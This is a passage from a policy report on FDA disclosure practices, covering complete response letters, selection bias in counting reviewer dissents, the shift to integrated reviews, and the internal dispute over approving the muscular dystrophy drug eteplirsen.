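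People interviewed by CSPI also doubted that AI was reliable enough to replace human review of redactions. The interviews ended in May 2025, so this view may be out of date. The FDA's worry about liability is harder to overcome, because someone at the agency will still be responsible for whatever it releases. But staff could check an AI's draft redactions instead of starting from an unredacted memo, which might save a lot of time.

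The FDA and the industry then negotiated how long the public should wait for packages on new uses. On 27 January, the industry asked for six months for priority supplements, which get a faster review, and 12 months for standard ones (FDA, 2026). It also agreed not to seek formal performance goals. On 5 February, the FDA offered to prioritize posting at 12 months, for priority supplements only (FDA, 2026). Five days later, the industry dropped its request for standard supplements but still wanted six months for priority ones (FDA minutes, 2026). On 24 February, the negotiators paused the discussion until their finance colleagues had talked about paying for staff (FDA, 2026).

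The proposal may have gone no further. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft agreement published in August, covers new types of meetings, inspections and fees in some detail but mentions no promise to post packages.

The talks also showed how little outsiders know about the FDA's performance. When the industry asked how long the agency takes to post a package, the FDA gave timeframes and promised to find out whether they were actual times or only targets.

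## Rejected drugs and later uses: reviews that are seldom published

Section 916 requires the FDA to publish its reviews only when it approves a drug. The public can therefore read a medical reviewer's argument against a drug that the FDA approved anyway. A memo arguing for a drug that the FDA refused usually stays in the agency's files, and comes out only if the sponsor reapplies and succeeds.

So when published memos show a dispute over approval, the losing side nearly always wanted to refuse the drug. This was true of all 12 disputed approvals that MacGregor and colleagues counted, because their sample contained only approved drugs.

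### How this skews a count of who was right

Suppose two FDA reviewers disagree about 20 drugs. The cautious reviewer wants to refuse all of them and the permissive reviewer wants to approve all of them. Their director approves ten and refuses ten. Three of the refused drugs later come back with better evidence and win approval. Suppose also that we eventually learn which of the 20 drugs do more good than harm:

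| Director's decision | Reviews published? | Good drugs | Bad drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Yes | 7 | 3 |
| Refused, then approved later | Yes, after the later approval | 3 | 0 |
| Refused for good | No | 1 | 6 |

The permissive reviewer was right about 11 drugs and the cautious reviewer about 9, so their records are similar. But an outside researcher sees only the first two rows, where the permissive reviewer was right about 10 of the 13 drugs and the cautious reviewer about 3. The cautious reviewer gets no credit for correctly opposing six bad drugs, because the director took that advice and the drugs never reached the market.

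The director also looks less accurate. The director made the right call on 13 of the 20 drugs (65%), but on only 7 of the 13 that the researcher can see (54%).

With other numbers the bias could shrink or even reverse, for example if sponsors often abandoned good drugs because they couldn't afford another trial. Outsiders can't tell the direction of the bias without the missing row.

Publishing the reviews of refused drugs would solve only part of this problem. Few patients take a refused drug, so researchers may never learn whether it works. A reviewer can also be right to refuse a drug that later turns out to work, if the evidence at the time was too weak. But with the reviews, researchers could at least count how often staff disagreed with a refusal and read their reasons.

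### Why the FDA kept refusals secret

According to *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026), the FDA long held that complete response letters (CRLs) about unapproved drugs were exempt from release under both FOIA and its own regulations. It published a letter only after approving the drug.

The FDA presumed that even an application's existence was confidential, so it also kept letters refusing applications confidential. This makes some commercial sense, because a sponsor may run another trial or fix its factory and try again, and in the meantime a competitor with a similar drug could learn from the letter what the FDA will demand. But the presumption looks odd when sponsors announce nearly all of their applications themselves.

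Secrecy also let sponsors choose what to say about a refusal. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a 2026 column by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, describes a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the press releases that sponsors issued afterwards. The FDA gave 687 reasons for refusal in the letters, about 11 per letter, and the press releases reflected 93 of them, or 14%. An investor, or a patient deciding whether to join the next trial, would have missed most of the FDA's objections by relying on a typical press release.

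In 2010, the FDA's transparency task force had already proposed disclosing each letter when the agency issued it. Industry objected that the letters contained confidential business information, and the FDA did not act. A later commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, supported publication at his confirmation hearing but eventually decided against it. After leaving office, he said the problem was the number of people it would take to redact the letters, not industry's objections.

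### Releases and pauses in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 letters about applications submitted between 2020 and 2024. The change was modest because the letters concerned drugs that the agency had since approved. RAPS, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, points out that readers could already find published letters by looking up each drug in Drugs@FDA. The new database put them in one place.

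The FDA went much further in its next release, on 4 September 2025, when it posted 89 letters that it had sent since 2024 about pending or withdrawn applications. It also promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them, with the usual redactions but with the companies' names left in.

These letters contained new information. Oncology Pipeline's *Real transparency on FDA rejections* highlighted the one about patritumab deruxtecan, a cancer drug whose application Daiichi Sankyo and Merck had withdrawn. In June 2024, the FDA had told Daiichi that one of its trials might not be good enough to confirm the drug's benefit.

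On 20 April 2026, an anonymous drug company petitioned the FDA to warn sponsors before publishing their letters and give them 10 days to contest the release, according to the trade publication BioSpace. The FDA stopped posting new letters that month but did not confirm the pause until July.

Within days of confirming the pause, the FDA began publishing letters again. On 10 July it posted 14, according to Fierce Biotech (2026), or 16, according to BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026). The agency had sent one of them, which rejected a liver cancer treatment from Hengrui and Elevar, only the day before. A spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the FDA would continue to publish "appropriately redacted" letters. Morrison complained that it wasn't clear what "appropriately redacted" meant.

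The agency was still arguing for disclosure on 2 October, when a deputy commissioner warned in the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) that sponsors' silence about the FDA's concerns "risks misleading patients and investors alike." On 12 November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the releases seemed to have stopped again.

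It is unclear whether that pause has ended. In *Watchdog Wednesday* on 2 December, Hobbs (2026) drew lessons for drug companies from two November rejections, of a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics and a product from Capricor Therapeutics. The FDA may have resumed posting letters by then, but companies sometimes release the letters they receive. Disc Medicine did so in February, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*.

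The policy has been this unstable partly because Section 916 doesn't require the FDA to publish letters about unapproved drugs. A new commissioner can drop the practice as easily as Makary adopted it.

### A letter is not a review

Even if the FDA published every letter immediately, outsiders wouldn't see the dissents. The FDA's introduction to its *Complete Response Letters* database describes a letter as reflecting "FDA's analysis" of the sponsor's data. The letter lists the deficiencies and often suggests how to fix them. It gives the agency's position, while the separate views of the statistician, the physicians and the other reviewers are in their own memos.

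Suppose the medical reviewer wanted to approve a drug but the division director refused. The FDA sends the sponsor a letter listing what is wrong with the application. If the agency publishes only that letter, readers can't tell that its own physician disagreed, and the agency could look more united than it was.

In the invented example, the researcher could use the letters to add the seven missing drugs to the list, along with the FDA's reasons for refusing them. That would help in judging the director, especially if later trials showed whether some of the drugs worked. The researcher still wouldn't know what each of the two reviewers had recommended, so the letters wouldn't help in judging them.

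To fill that gap, the FDA would have to release the discipline reviews and the summary review for refused drugs. It could waive the protection for its own deliberations, but it would still have to remove the sponsor's secrets from hundreds of pages instead of one letter. If it released a favorable memo while the sponsor was still seeking approval, the company could also quote the memo to politicians and patient groups to press the FDA to change its mind. This risk mostly disappears once the sponsor has given up on the drug, so abandoned applications seem the best place to start.

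### Objections to publishing the letters

RAPS's *Expert* reports that Eva Temkin, an attorney at Arnold & Porter, told a conference in June 2026 that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. Dickos and Butler also complain that the FDA reversed its longstanding position without formal notice or a request for public comment. They had thought lawsuits might follow, but by late April they had not seen widespread litigation.

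The FDA says the releases comply with an executive order telling agencies to publish scientific information that could affect important public policies or private decisions. This is a weak answer to the legal objection, since an executive order doesn't repeal a regulation. The agency seems to want a stronger legal basis. In April 2026 Makary asked Congress for explicit authority to release the letters' contents. The FDA also planned to propose a rule in October to "clarify and expand" the commissioner's discretion, though RAPS notes that agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years. The rule would also abolish the presumption that an application's existence is confidential.

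Companies' main commercial objection is that the FDA makes mistakes when it redacts. Fierce Biotech reports that the April petition listed published letters, including those to Lykos Therapeutics and Stealth BioTherapeutics, in which the agency had allegedly left material it should have removed. Capricor said the FDA gave it no warning before publishing an earlier letter about its cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and accused the agency of misinterpreting its data.

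Advance notice seems a reasonable request, and the FDA could grant it and still publish. The company knows better than the redactors which details a competitor could use. But it has an incentive to claim that everything is secret, so the FDA would need to keep the final say and stick to a short deadline.

It is less clear that publication hurts companies as a group. Analysts told BioSpace that investors saw the July 2025 release as "unanimously positive." Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Pauses Release of New CRL’s Following Citizen’s Petition* (2026) suggests that small companies could benefit most, because they often have less experience with the FDA and can learn from other companies' mistakes. Disc's chief executive told investors he was proud to be part of the new standard of openness, even though the FDA's letter had rejected his company's drug. But a company with a drug under review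 may reasonably care more about keeping its own secrets than about helping its rivals learn.

RAPS also reports a concern that publication could hinder discussion between the FDA and sponsors. If staff expect investors and journalists to read a letter, they might make it shorter and vaguer, leaving out detail the sponsor needs to fix the application. But an official who expects outside criticism might explain the decision more carefully.

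Morrison thinks the debate over secrecy and openness has distracted people from Gottlieb's problem of who redacts the letters and how long redaction takes. This seems right, and it applies much more strongly to the reviews, which are far longer.

### New uses for drugs already on the market

Some dissents against approval are also hard to find. FDA staff may disagree about an efficacy supplement, but the agency doesn't have to post the review package until it has received three FOIA requests for it.

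This affects many decisions, because the FDA approves perhaps six times as many supplements as novel drugs. MacGregor and colleagues' sample included about 35 novel drug approvals a year but left out supplements, so it doesn't show how often staff disagree about them.

Releasing packages on request also biases which ones get published. People are more likely to ask for a package if the decision was controversial or the drug makes a lot of money. A researcher who counted dissents only in the posted packages might overestimate how common disputes over new uses are, because nobody had asked for the packages without them. The researcher could also underestimate how common they are, because outsiders can't request a package over an internal dispute they have never heard of.

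The 2025–26 user-fee talks could have brought automatic publication for some supplements. When negotiators paused the discussion in February, the two sides were only six months apart on priority supplements. But industry had already given up on standard supplements and on formal performance goals, so any deal would have been partial and hard to enforce.

Probably no commitment remained in the August 2026 draft agreement, which would leave the three-request rule in place. Congress could still change the rule when it renews the user-fee program, which Morrison expects it to do by the end of September 2027, but someone would have to pay for the extra redactors.

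## The move from separate reviews to one integrated review

The FDA must publish its reviews of the drugs it approves, but it has a lot of freedom over their format. Since 2019, its drug center has been replacing separate reviews from each discipline with an integrated review, a single document that the review team writes together. The FDA expects this to make its reasoning easier to follow. Critics worry that outsiders will no longer be able to tell what each reviewer thought.

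### Why the FDA changed the format

The FDA announced the change in June 2019 in the Federal Register (2019), the government's official journal. Approval packages could run to hundreds of pages, and some readers struggled to tell from them why the agency had approved a drug.

The FDA had already tried another remedy, a pilot program to publish parts of sponsors' clinical study reports. It wanted a handful of companies to take part, but only one agreed. In the 2019 notice, the agency said it was considering whether to focus on integrated reviews instead of releasing study reports. That change could reduce the underlying detail available to researchers who wanted more of it.

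FDA staff also complained about the old format. According to the FDA's *New Drugs Regulatory Program Modernization* (2020), the transcript of a public workshop that October, reviewers had told the agency that they spent time summarizing what other disciplines had already written, and that their comments on a single problem could be scattered across several reviews.

The FDA had already used an intermediate format, called the Unireview, for some drugs. Reviewers from each discipline wrote their own complete section of a single document, so someone interested in a particular side effect might find the physician's view hundreds of pages away from the toxicologist's.

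### How a team writes an integrated review

The team organizes its work around "review issues," which are problems that affect the assessment of benefit or risk, such as the failure of one of several trials or a serious side effect that the drug might have caused. The team tries to identify these issues at a meeting early in the review, or before the sponsor applies. It then discusses them at regular joint meetings with the official who will sign the decision.

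Reviewers from different disciplines write up each issue together. A clinical data scientist prepares the standard safety tables, and a medical editor formats the document and tries to make it read as if one person had written it. John Farley, who directed the FDA's infectious disease office, told the workshop that the editors were not there to fix the science.

Supervisors have had to adapt too. Kellie Reynolds, a division director in clinical pharmacology, used to comment on each reviewer's full draft. Now about 20 people, many of whom don't report to her, might be writing the same document, so she goes to more team meetings and gives more of her comments orally. Reynolds thinks the new process works better. The public wouldn't normally have seen her written comments, but spoken ones probably leave less evidence for an inspector general or a court.

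### An old package and a new one

The main differences, based on the FDA's descriptions at the workshop, are as follows:

| What a reader wants to know | Package with separate reviews | Package with an integrated review |
|---|---|---|
| Why the FDA approved the drug | Summary review and office director memo | Executive summary, by senior officials, the cross-discipline team leader and the medical reviewer |
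| Whether the drug works | Medical and statistical reviews | One joint assessment, with extra analyses in an appendix |
| Whether it is safe | Mainly the medical review | One joint assessment, with detailed data in an appendix |
| How the body handles it | Clinical pharmacology review | Summary in the joint assessment, with study reviews in an appendix |
| What animal studies found | Nonclinical review | Summary in the joint assessment, with study reviews in an appendix |
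| The drug's regulatory history | Repeated in several reviews | One section by the project manager |
| What each discipline recommended | Its own review | Clear if the disciplines disagreed and said so; otherwise often unclear |

The package still includes the approval letter, the label and the list of staff. The drug center stopped posting minutes and correspondence in 2018, before it began piloting integrated reviews, so that change was separate from the move to the new format.

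### Where a dissent should appear

In its 2019 notice, the FDA described the parts of the new document but not where reviewers should put their disagreements. By the 2020 workshop it had decided where these should go, and it repeated the instructions in a later notice in the Federal Register (2024). The executive summary should describe any differences of scientific opinion, and the joint assessment should include "any dissenting data interpretations." Reviewers who disagree with significant parts of either section, or with the decision itself, can add separate reviews at the end.

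If the statistician thinks a trial failed and the physicians think it succeeded, the team describes the problem, the analyses and each side's conclusion in the integrated review. The signing official says which side he or she agrees with and why. When the dispute concerns approval, the label or postmarketing studies, the FDA also expects a separate, detailed review from the dissenter and publishes it after redaction.

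If teams follow this design, readers should find disputes easier to understand than when the two sides argued in different documents and didn't always answer each other. But it is less clear what happens to disagreements that the team settles. Livornese (2024), in *CDER Wants YOU to Tell It How to Improve the Integrated Review*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, complains that the separate reviews at the end would leave out settled disagreements. FDA officials said in 2020 that teams should describe "meaningful differences" on important issues even after resolving them. The 2024 notice doesn't repeat this instruction, and in any case the team decides which differences were meaningful.

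Reviewers can also have doubts that fall short of dissent. The FDA's summary of the workshop gives the example of a reviewer who is skeptical about a sponsor's explanation for missing data. The rules for recording dissent wouldn't cover such doubts.

I think the biggest change is in what happens if a reviewer does nothing.

Statisticians used to have to write a review and make a recommendation whether or not anyone disagreed. In an integrated review, a statistician who says nothing appears to agree, and one who objects may have to write an extra document, perhaps close to the approval deadline. Reviewers will probably still write down serious objections, but they may not bother with milder doubts.

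### The FDA's case for the new format

The FDA's best argument for the integrated review is that reviewers' concerns now reach the decision-maker sooner. Farley said that under the old system he might not have learned until a month before a decision that a sponsor had changed the primary endpoint, the main result by which a trial is judged. A researcher might value finding such a change deep in a published review, but patients benefit more if the official who signs the decision learns of it in time.

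Farley also thought separate reviews encouraged disciplines to form camps, leaving the signing official to sort out their disagreements in the last month. He expected the joint meetings to make disagreement more normal.

Staff who had used the format mostly liked it. In surveys that the FDA presented at the workshop, 72% of reviewers said the process enabled effective collaboration between disciplines, and 83% said they had enough time to think through important issues. Five of the six office or division directors surveyed said the finished reviews weren't missing important information, and the sixth was neutral. But FDA staff can look up whatever a review leaves out, so they can't easily judge whether it gives outsiders enough information.

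The agency could have introduced the meetings and still kept the separate memos. The main argument against doing both is that it would take more staff time. Aliza Thompson, a deputy division director, said her division was always short of medical officers and that avoiding repetition was one of the integrated format's great attractions.

### What researchers could lose

Endpoints News' *Academics and researchers raise concerns with FDA's plan for 'integrated reviews'* reported that more than 50 academics had asked the FDA in a comment to keep its original reviews. Two of the researchers who wrote the critique by Herder and colleagues had organized the comment, which 54 people signed. The critique lists information that appears in individual reviews but never in published articles, such as details of trial protocols, complete sets of side effects, and the FDA's and the sponsor's separate analyses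 of the same data. The reviews also showed whether each reviewer thought the drug should be approved.

Herder and colleagues concede that the old reviews were sometimes so long that important safety information was hard to find. But they doubt that busy doctors will read an integrated review either, and would prefer the FDA to write better summaries and keep the individual reviews for researchers.

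Joseph Ross, a Yale professor of medicine, told the workshop that he had trouble finding information in the two sample reviews the FDA provided. The summaries of individual trials were short and had no figures or tables. This matters because many trials never appear in journals, and the FDA's medical reviewer may be the only person outside the company who has seen the data. Ross acknowledged that two samples might not be enough to judge. The FDA replied in its summary that the integrated review keeps the same level of detail as earlier reviews and has a table of the submitted trials.

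Jonathan Darrow, a Harvard researcher who had looked through hundreds of FDA reviews, raised a harder problem. He recalled finding, on page 320 of one review, that the developers of the eye treatment Luxturna had switched from the usual measure of vision to a custom scale. The switch was worth knowing about even if nobody disagreed over it. Farley answered that reviewers should raise such a change as a review issue. Darrow pointed out that the switch came before the final phase of trials, so a team might not see it as an issue. He seems right, because a document organized around what the team considers important will tend to leave out facts whose importance only outsiders notice.

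### Industry wants the detail too

According to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Integrated Review Doc*, groups across the pharmaceutical world asked the FDA to keep the detailed memos and individual opinions. Companies use past reviews to work out what the agency will accept. The National Health Council's *Integrated Assessment of Marketing Applications Virtual Workshop* (2020), a letter from a coalition of mostly patient groups, warned that without this detail, newer companies might take longer to apply.

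The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade group, found the new format clearer and easier to navigate. But BIO (2020) warned that reviews organized around issues could omit subjects that turned out not to be a problem. A company planning a trial may want information about those subjects because it shows which choices the FDA accepted without complaint.

Livornese found that integrated reviews often give conclusions without the reasoning or calculations behind them. The blog's lawyers had sometimes found mathematical errors in the underlying reviews. Such errors are harder to spot if the FDA publishes only the result.

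When the FDA asked companies for advice on writing as a team, BIO recommended putting one person in charge of making sure that everyone is heard and that the document "speaks with one voice." This is sensible advice for a sponsor trying to persuade a regulator, but it is riskier for the regulator, whose readers may want to know that its experts disagreed.

### Dovato, Balversa and the law

Herder and colleagues argue that integrated reviews may violate the 2007 law on publishing approval packages. They cite Dovato, an HIV drug approved in 2019, which they say was the first to receive an integrated review. Reviewers wrote no individual reviews of Dovato, so the FDA had none to publish.

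The law requires a summary of every discipline's conclusions, and the critics say a single joint assessment might not qualify. They add that merging reviewers' work could violate the ban on altering it, and that a team that plays down its disagreements could violate the requirement to report them.

The argument about altering reviews looks weak, because the ban applies only to final reviews and an unwritten memo was never final. The other arguments depend on what each integrated review contains. It probably satisfies the law if it gives each discipline's conclusion and explains the disputes, but the FDA could be violating the law if it leaves them out.

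In a letter responding to Herder and colleagues, the FDA denied that integrated reviews "circumvent" its legal obligations. Gregory Curfman, a medical journal editor speaking for himself at the workshop, was less sure. He thought the law assumed that individual reviews would exist, and said courts would not defer to the FDA's interpretation if the text was clear.

The approval package for Balversa, a cancer drug, contained a "multidiscipline review" instead of separate reviews. In October 2019, Public Citizen requested any documents by individual reviewers that had contributed to it. The FDA didn't respond, so the group sued. The agency then said it had no such records, and Public Citizen dropped the case, so the court never ruled on whether the format was legal.

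Public Citizen presents the Balversa case as a consequence of the 2019 change, but "multidisciplinary review" is the FDA's name for the older Unireview. The Balversa document may therefore have had a separate section for each discipline. Either way, the group could not obtain individual memos because none existed.

The 2007 law requires the FDA to publish discipline reviews only if the agency has "generated" them, so this duty to publish doesn't require the agency to write them. Herder and colleagues call this a loophole that nobody appreciated at the time.

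Congress could close the loophole by requiring the reviewers in each discipline to record a separate recommendation. A signed page from the statistician, with a recommendation and any remaining doubts, would still give readers much of what they need to identify a disagreement, without bringing back hundreds of pages of overlapping memos.

### How far the format has spread

By the October 2020 workshop, 17 of the drug center's divisions had moved to the new process. They had finished 12 integrated reviews and were working on 21 more. The FDA hoped to use the format for all new drug applications, including supplements, "in the near future."

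Four years later, according to the Federal Register, the FDA had introduced the integrated review for new molecular entities, original biologics and some efficacy supplements. It planned to add other applications, again "in the near future." The FDA's undated web page *New Drugs Regulatory Program Modernization* gives the same scope. So most novel drugs approved by the drug center in 2026 probably have integrated reviews, though neither document gives a number.

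In the 2024 notice, the FDA also asked the public whether the new reviews were as useful as the old ones and whether any information had become hard to find. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on its integrated review* reported that the agency published reviews of three products alongside the request. Comments were due by 12 December 2024. The FDA's page lists the questions but doesn't show what people answered or whether the agency changed anything.

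Livornese suggested posting the individual reviews alongside the integrated one, assuming that they already exist. That assumption conflicts with what the critics found for Dovato and with the FDA's answer about Balversa.

### Testing whether dissent has declined

The surveys the FDA presented in 2020 covered collaboration, efficiency and missing information, but not how often reviewers recorded a disagreement. MacGregor and colleagues found disagreements in 24% of packages from before the change, which provides a baseline. Researchers could apply the same method to integrated reviews and check whether the figure is lower.

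If the true rate had halved to 12%, a study would need about 160 packages in each format for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. This is feasible, since it amounts to four or five years of novel drug approvals at the 2011–2015 pace. But only 7% of packages contained disputes over approval itself. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 650 packages in each format, or more than 18 years of approvals, so a study could easily miss a large decline in the most serious disputes.

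The drugs themselves may also have changed since 2015. Researchers could make a better comparison by using packages from the same years, since some divisions adopted the format before others. They would also have to allow for disagreements being easier to find in an integrated review, which could raise the count even if staff recorded fewer. For each package, they could note whether a reader can tell what every discipline recommended.

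Even a clear decline would be hard to interpret, because reviewers might be settling more disputes in the new meetings or keeping their objections to themselves. An anonymous survey could help distinguish these explanations by asking reviewers whether they had an important disagreement that the published review left out.

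## Published disputes over eteplirsen, aducanumab, Elevidys and COVID-19 vaccines

In four disputes since 2016, the FDA has published enough internal memos for outsiders to follow most of the argument. Each time, senior officials overruled at least some of the reviewers. They were more permissive than those reviewers on the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen, the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab and the gene therapy Elevidys, but a center director was stricter on COVID-19 vaccines.

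### Eteplirsen: the evidence

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. Boys with the disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting. They gradually lose the ability to walk, and they die young of heart or lung failure. The FDA had not approved any drug specifically for the disease when Sarepta Therapeutics applied in June 2015 to sell eteplirsen. The drug makes muscle cells skip one section of the dystrophin gene's instructions so that they can read the rest and build a shorter protein. It might help the roughly 13% of patients who have suitable mutations.

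In *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, Borio (2016) reviewed the case as the FDA's acting chief scientist. Sarepta's main trial had only 12 boys. Four took a lower dose, four a higher dose, and four a placebo for 24 weeks before switching to the drug. The trial failed on its main measure, six-minute walking distance, at both 24 and 48 weeks. After three and a half years, reviewers couldn't distinguish the boys' decline from that of similar boys who had never taken eteplirsen.

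The remaining option was accelerated approval. This pathway lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory measurement, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The sponsor must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Everyone at the FDA accepted dystrophin as a sensible surrogate, but they disagreed about how much of it eteplirsen produced and whether that was enough.

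Sarepta measured dystrophin in two ways. One test counts the muscle fibers that contain any dystrophin. The other, a Western blot, measures how much of the protein is present.

| Test | Tissue compared | Result | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber count, first 48 weeks | The 12 boys, before and during treatment | On a blinded re-reading, a rise on the lower dose only | Sarepta's original, much better result came from a reader who knew which samples were later |
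| Fiber count, week 180 | 11 treated boys and 9 untreated samples | 1.1% of fibers positive without treatment, 17.4% with it | Six of the untreated samples came from other boys |
| Western blot, week 180 | The same | An average of 0.93% of normal dystrophin after treatment | The same; the samples also came from different muscles, and some had been frozen for years |
| Western blot, second trial, week 48 | 12 other boys, before and after treatment | An average rise of 0.22% to 0.32% of normal | The rise is very small |

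The last row mattered most because both sides agreed that the comparison was sound, but its data arrived late. In June 2016, after its deadline had passed, the FDA told Sarepta that it expected to approve the drug within four business days if new biopsies showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin. According to the Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, Sarepta had complained of "dire financial constraints" and demanded a written assurance of this kind. The results were so disappointing that the FDA didn't act within the four days.

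### Woodcock against her staff

The neurology reviewers all thought the FDA should send a complete response letter for eteplirsen. The statisticians and clinical pharmacologists agreed. Ellis Unger, the office director who would normally have signed the decision, and John Jenkins, who ran the Office of New Drugs, also agreed, but Janet Woodcock, the center director, wanted to approve the drug.

The advisory committee met in April 2016, before the second trial's results were available. It voted 7–6 against accelerated approval. It also voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the main trial had not provided substantial evidence that eteplirsen worked. More than 50 people had registered to speak, and Unger received 2,792 emails urging approval.

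Woodcock based her case on uncertainty about how much dystrophin a boy needs. Experts had proposed a minimum of about 10% of normal. She thought this figure came from older fiber tests, which seemed to give results about ten percentage points higher than Western blots when dystrophin was low. In the scientific literature, she found patients with 3% to 10% of normal dystrophin whose disease was milder than typical Duchenne. She also cited boys with another mutation, who may produce traces of dystrophin naturally and who kept walking about two years longer than others.

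The benefit also did not have to be dramatic, because another six months of walking would matter a great deal to a child. Woodcock told the advisory committee that the FDA works hard to avoid approving useless drugs but thinks much less about the opposite mistake of refusing a drug that works, which harms patients with fatal diseases.

Unger agreed that eteplirsen produced some dystrophin and that nobody knew the minimum useful amount. But he thought this ignorance counted against approval, because nobody could call a benefit reasonably likely without being able to relate a given amount of dystrophin to a boy's health. Sarepta's interim chief executive had warned the advisory committee against comparing the company's dystrophin measurements with those in the literature.

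Unger also considered the effect hopelessly small. A trace of a missing enzyme might do a lot of good, but dystrophin is a structural protein that absorbs shock. He compared the dystrophin increase of three parts in a thousand to clearing 1/32 of an inch from a sidewalk under 10 inches of snow.

The main disagreement was over the burden of proof. Woodcock argued that because no threshold was known, small increases could help, and Unger answered that she had to show they probably would. He seems right about the burden, since the standard is "reasonably likely" and not "possible." But no regulation defines "reasonably likely," so two people could honestly apply it differently to the same evidence.

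Unger also argued that approval could hurt patients. Many boys were receiving weekly infusions through permanent catheters, which can cause serious infections. Some families might stop steroids, which do seem to help, and boys taking eteplirsen might refuse to join trials of better drugs. He and Woodcock both wanted Sarepta to test higher doses, but Unger wanted the company to do it before approval.

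### What readers could check

Unger's appeal gives the second trial's result for each boy, so readers can check the calculations. The average rise is 0.28% of normal, but two of the 12 boys account for almost two thirds of the total increase, and the median rise is only 0.1%. This could mean that the drug is even weaker than the average suggests or, as Woodcock thought, that some boys respond to it and others don't.

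Woodcock also claimed that boys with more dystrophin had declined more slowly. Her memo gives data for nine boys from the first trial who could still walk and had a biopsy at week 180. Their dystrophin levels had a correlation of about 0.8 with the change in their scores on a set of movement tasks (1 would be perfect) and about 0.5 with the change in their six-minute walk results. Unger called the relationship between dystrophin and clinical effect "poor," which understates the first correlation. But nine boys is a very small sample, Woodcock emphasized the measure with the stronger correlation, and boys who make more dystrophin may have had milder disease to begin with.

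Sarepta had already published those nine boys' results in its briefing document for the advisory committee. While writing his final memo, Unger noticed a problem that was not yet public. Sarepta's first analysis found dystrophin in 13% of the boys' muscle fibers before treatment, but a later analysis with a new method found it in only 1.1%. For the three boys whose tissue the company tested with both methods, the results differed by more than a factor of ten. The 17.4% measured at week 180 would hardly be an improvement over the first baseline.

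Woodcock answered the general point in her memo by noting that the laboratory had changed its method substantially and that untreated samples from other boys also scored very low with the new method, so the old baseline was the wrong comparison. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain why the two methods disagreed so much. Readers know about the problem because the FDA published the losing side's memo.

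### Unger's appeal and the commissioner's ruling

Unger appealed to the commissioner on 18 July 2016, four days after Woodcock signed her decision. The agency's dispute board, which Borio chaired, concluded that Unger had an adequate chance to make his case and that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence. It did not recommend sending the decision back to her.

However, the board found Woodcock's early and extensive involvement "troubling." On 4 May, before she had seen even drafts of the reviewers' final memos, she told them she intended to approve the drug. She signed her own memo two days before Unger finished his, though she wrote in it that she had read his review. She told the board she already knew his views.

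One reviewer, who spoke to the board anonymously, knew the dystrophin literature very well and could have commented on Woodcock's reading of it, but didn't bother because Woodcock seemed to have made up her mind. So even this unusually full record lacks an expert's criticism of the central argument.

Woodcock also told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and that without approval it would not have enough money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. Sarepta's need for money isn't evidence that eteplirsen works, though it might be a good reason to want the drug approved.

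The board also noticed a gap in the procedure, because only Woodcock, Unger's opponent in the dispute, had reviewed his scientific arguments. It urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or appoint a panel to do so. Borio added that, in her own opinion, the data did not support accelerated approval.

Califf deferred to Woodcock instead. On 13 September he sent a draft of his ruling to the officials involved and gave them about a day to point out "significant factual errors." According to the Pink Sheet, Borio replied that the draft did not mention the 0.3% increase. Unger objected to Califf's claim that the case would not set a precedent, and listed ten other rare diseases to which the same reasoning could apply. The final version did describe the dispute over the amount of dystrophin, so the objections apparently improved the explanation without changing the result.

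BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, reported that Califf addressed the remark about Sarepta's finances and found that Woodcock had not "succumbed to pressure" from patients, the press or others. According to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016), he later gave a more general reason for staying out, saying he didn't think a political appointee should be "delving into individual product decisions." That principle is reasonable, but it meant the last stage of the appeal could not settle Unger's question.

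### What followed the eteplirsen approval

The FDA approved eteplirsen (Exondys 51) on 19 September 2016 and required Sarepta to run another trial. RAPS quoted Unger's objections in its report on the approval, and more emails between officials came out later. Publication came too late to affect the approval.

It did start a dispute over a 2013 journal article that had described a large increase in dystrophin in Sarepta's first trial. Borio called the article misleading in her memo, and Califf publicly asked for a retraction. The lead author told Retraction Watch, in *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*, that the allegations were "unfounded." According to BioSpace's *Sarepta's Exondys 51 Saga Continues as More Details About FDA's Criticism Uncovered*, the authors offered an erratum with a new table that November, but Unger rejected it because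 they had left the text and conclusions unchanged. The attempt to have the article retracted failed, according to Retraction Watch's *Released FDA docs reveal details of agency's (failed) attempt to retract paper*, which draws on documents that the FDA released because of a lawsuit.

Unger's fear of a precedent looks well founded. When Sarepta applied to sell a related drug, golodirsen, on the same kind of evidence, the FDA at first refused. The Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that staff worried about infections and kidney damage as well as the surrogate endpoint. Sarepta appealed, and Peter Stein, who by then ran the Office of New Drugs, granted the appeal but criticized the company for failing to run eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time.

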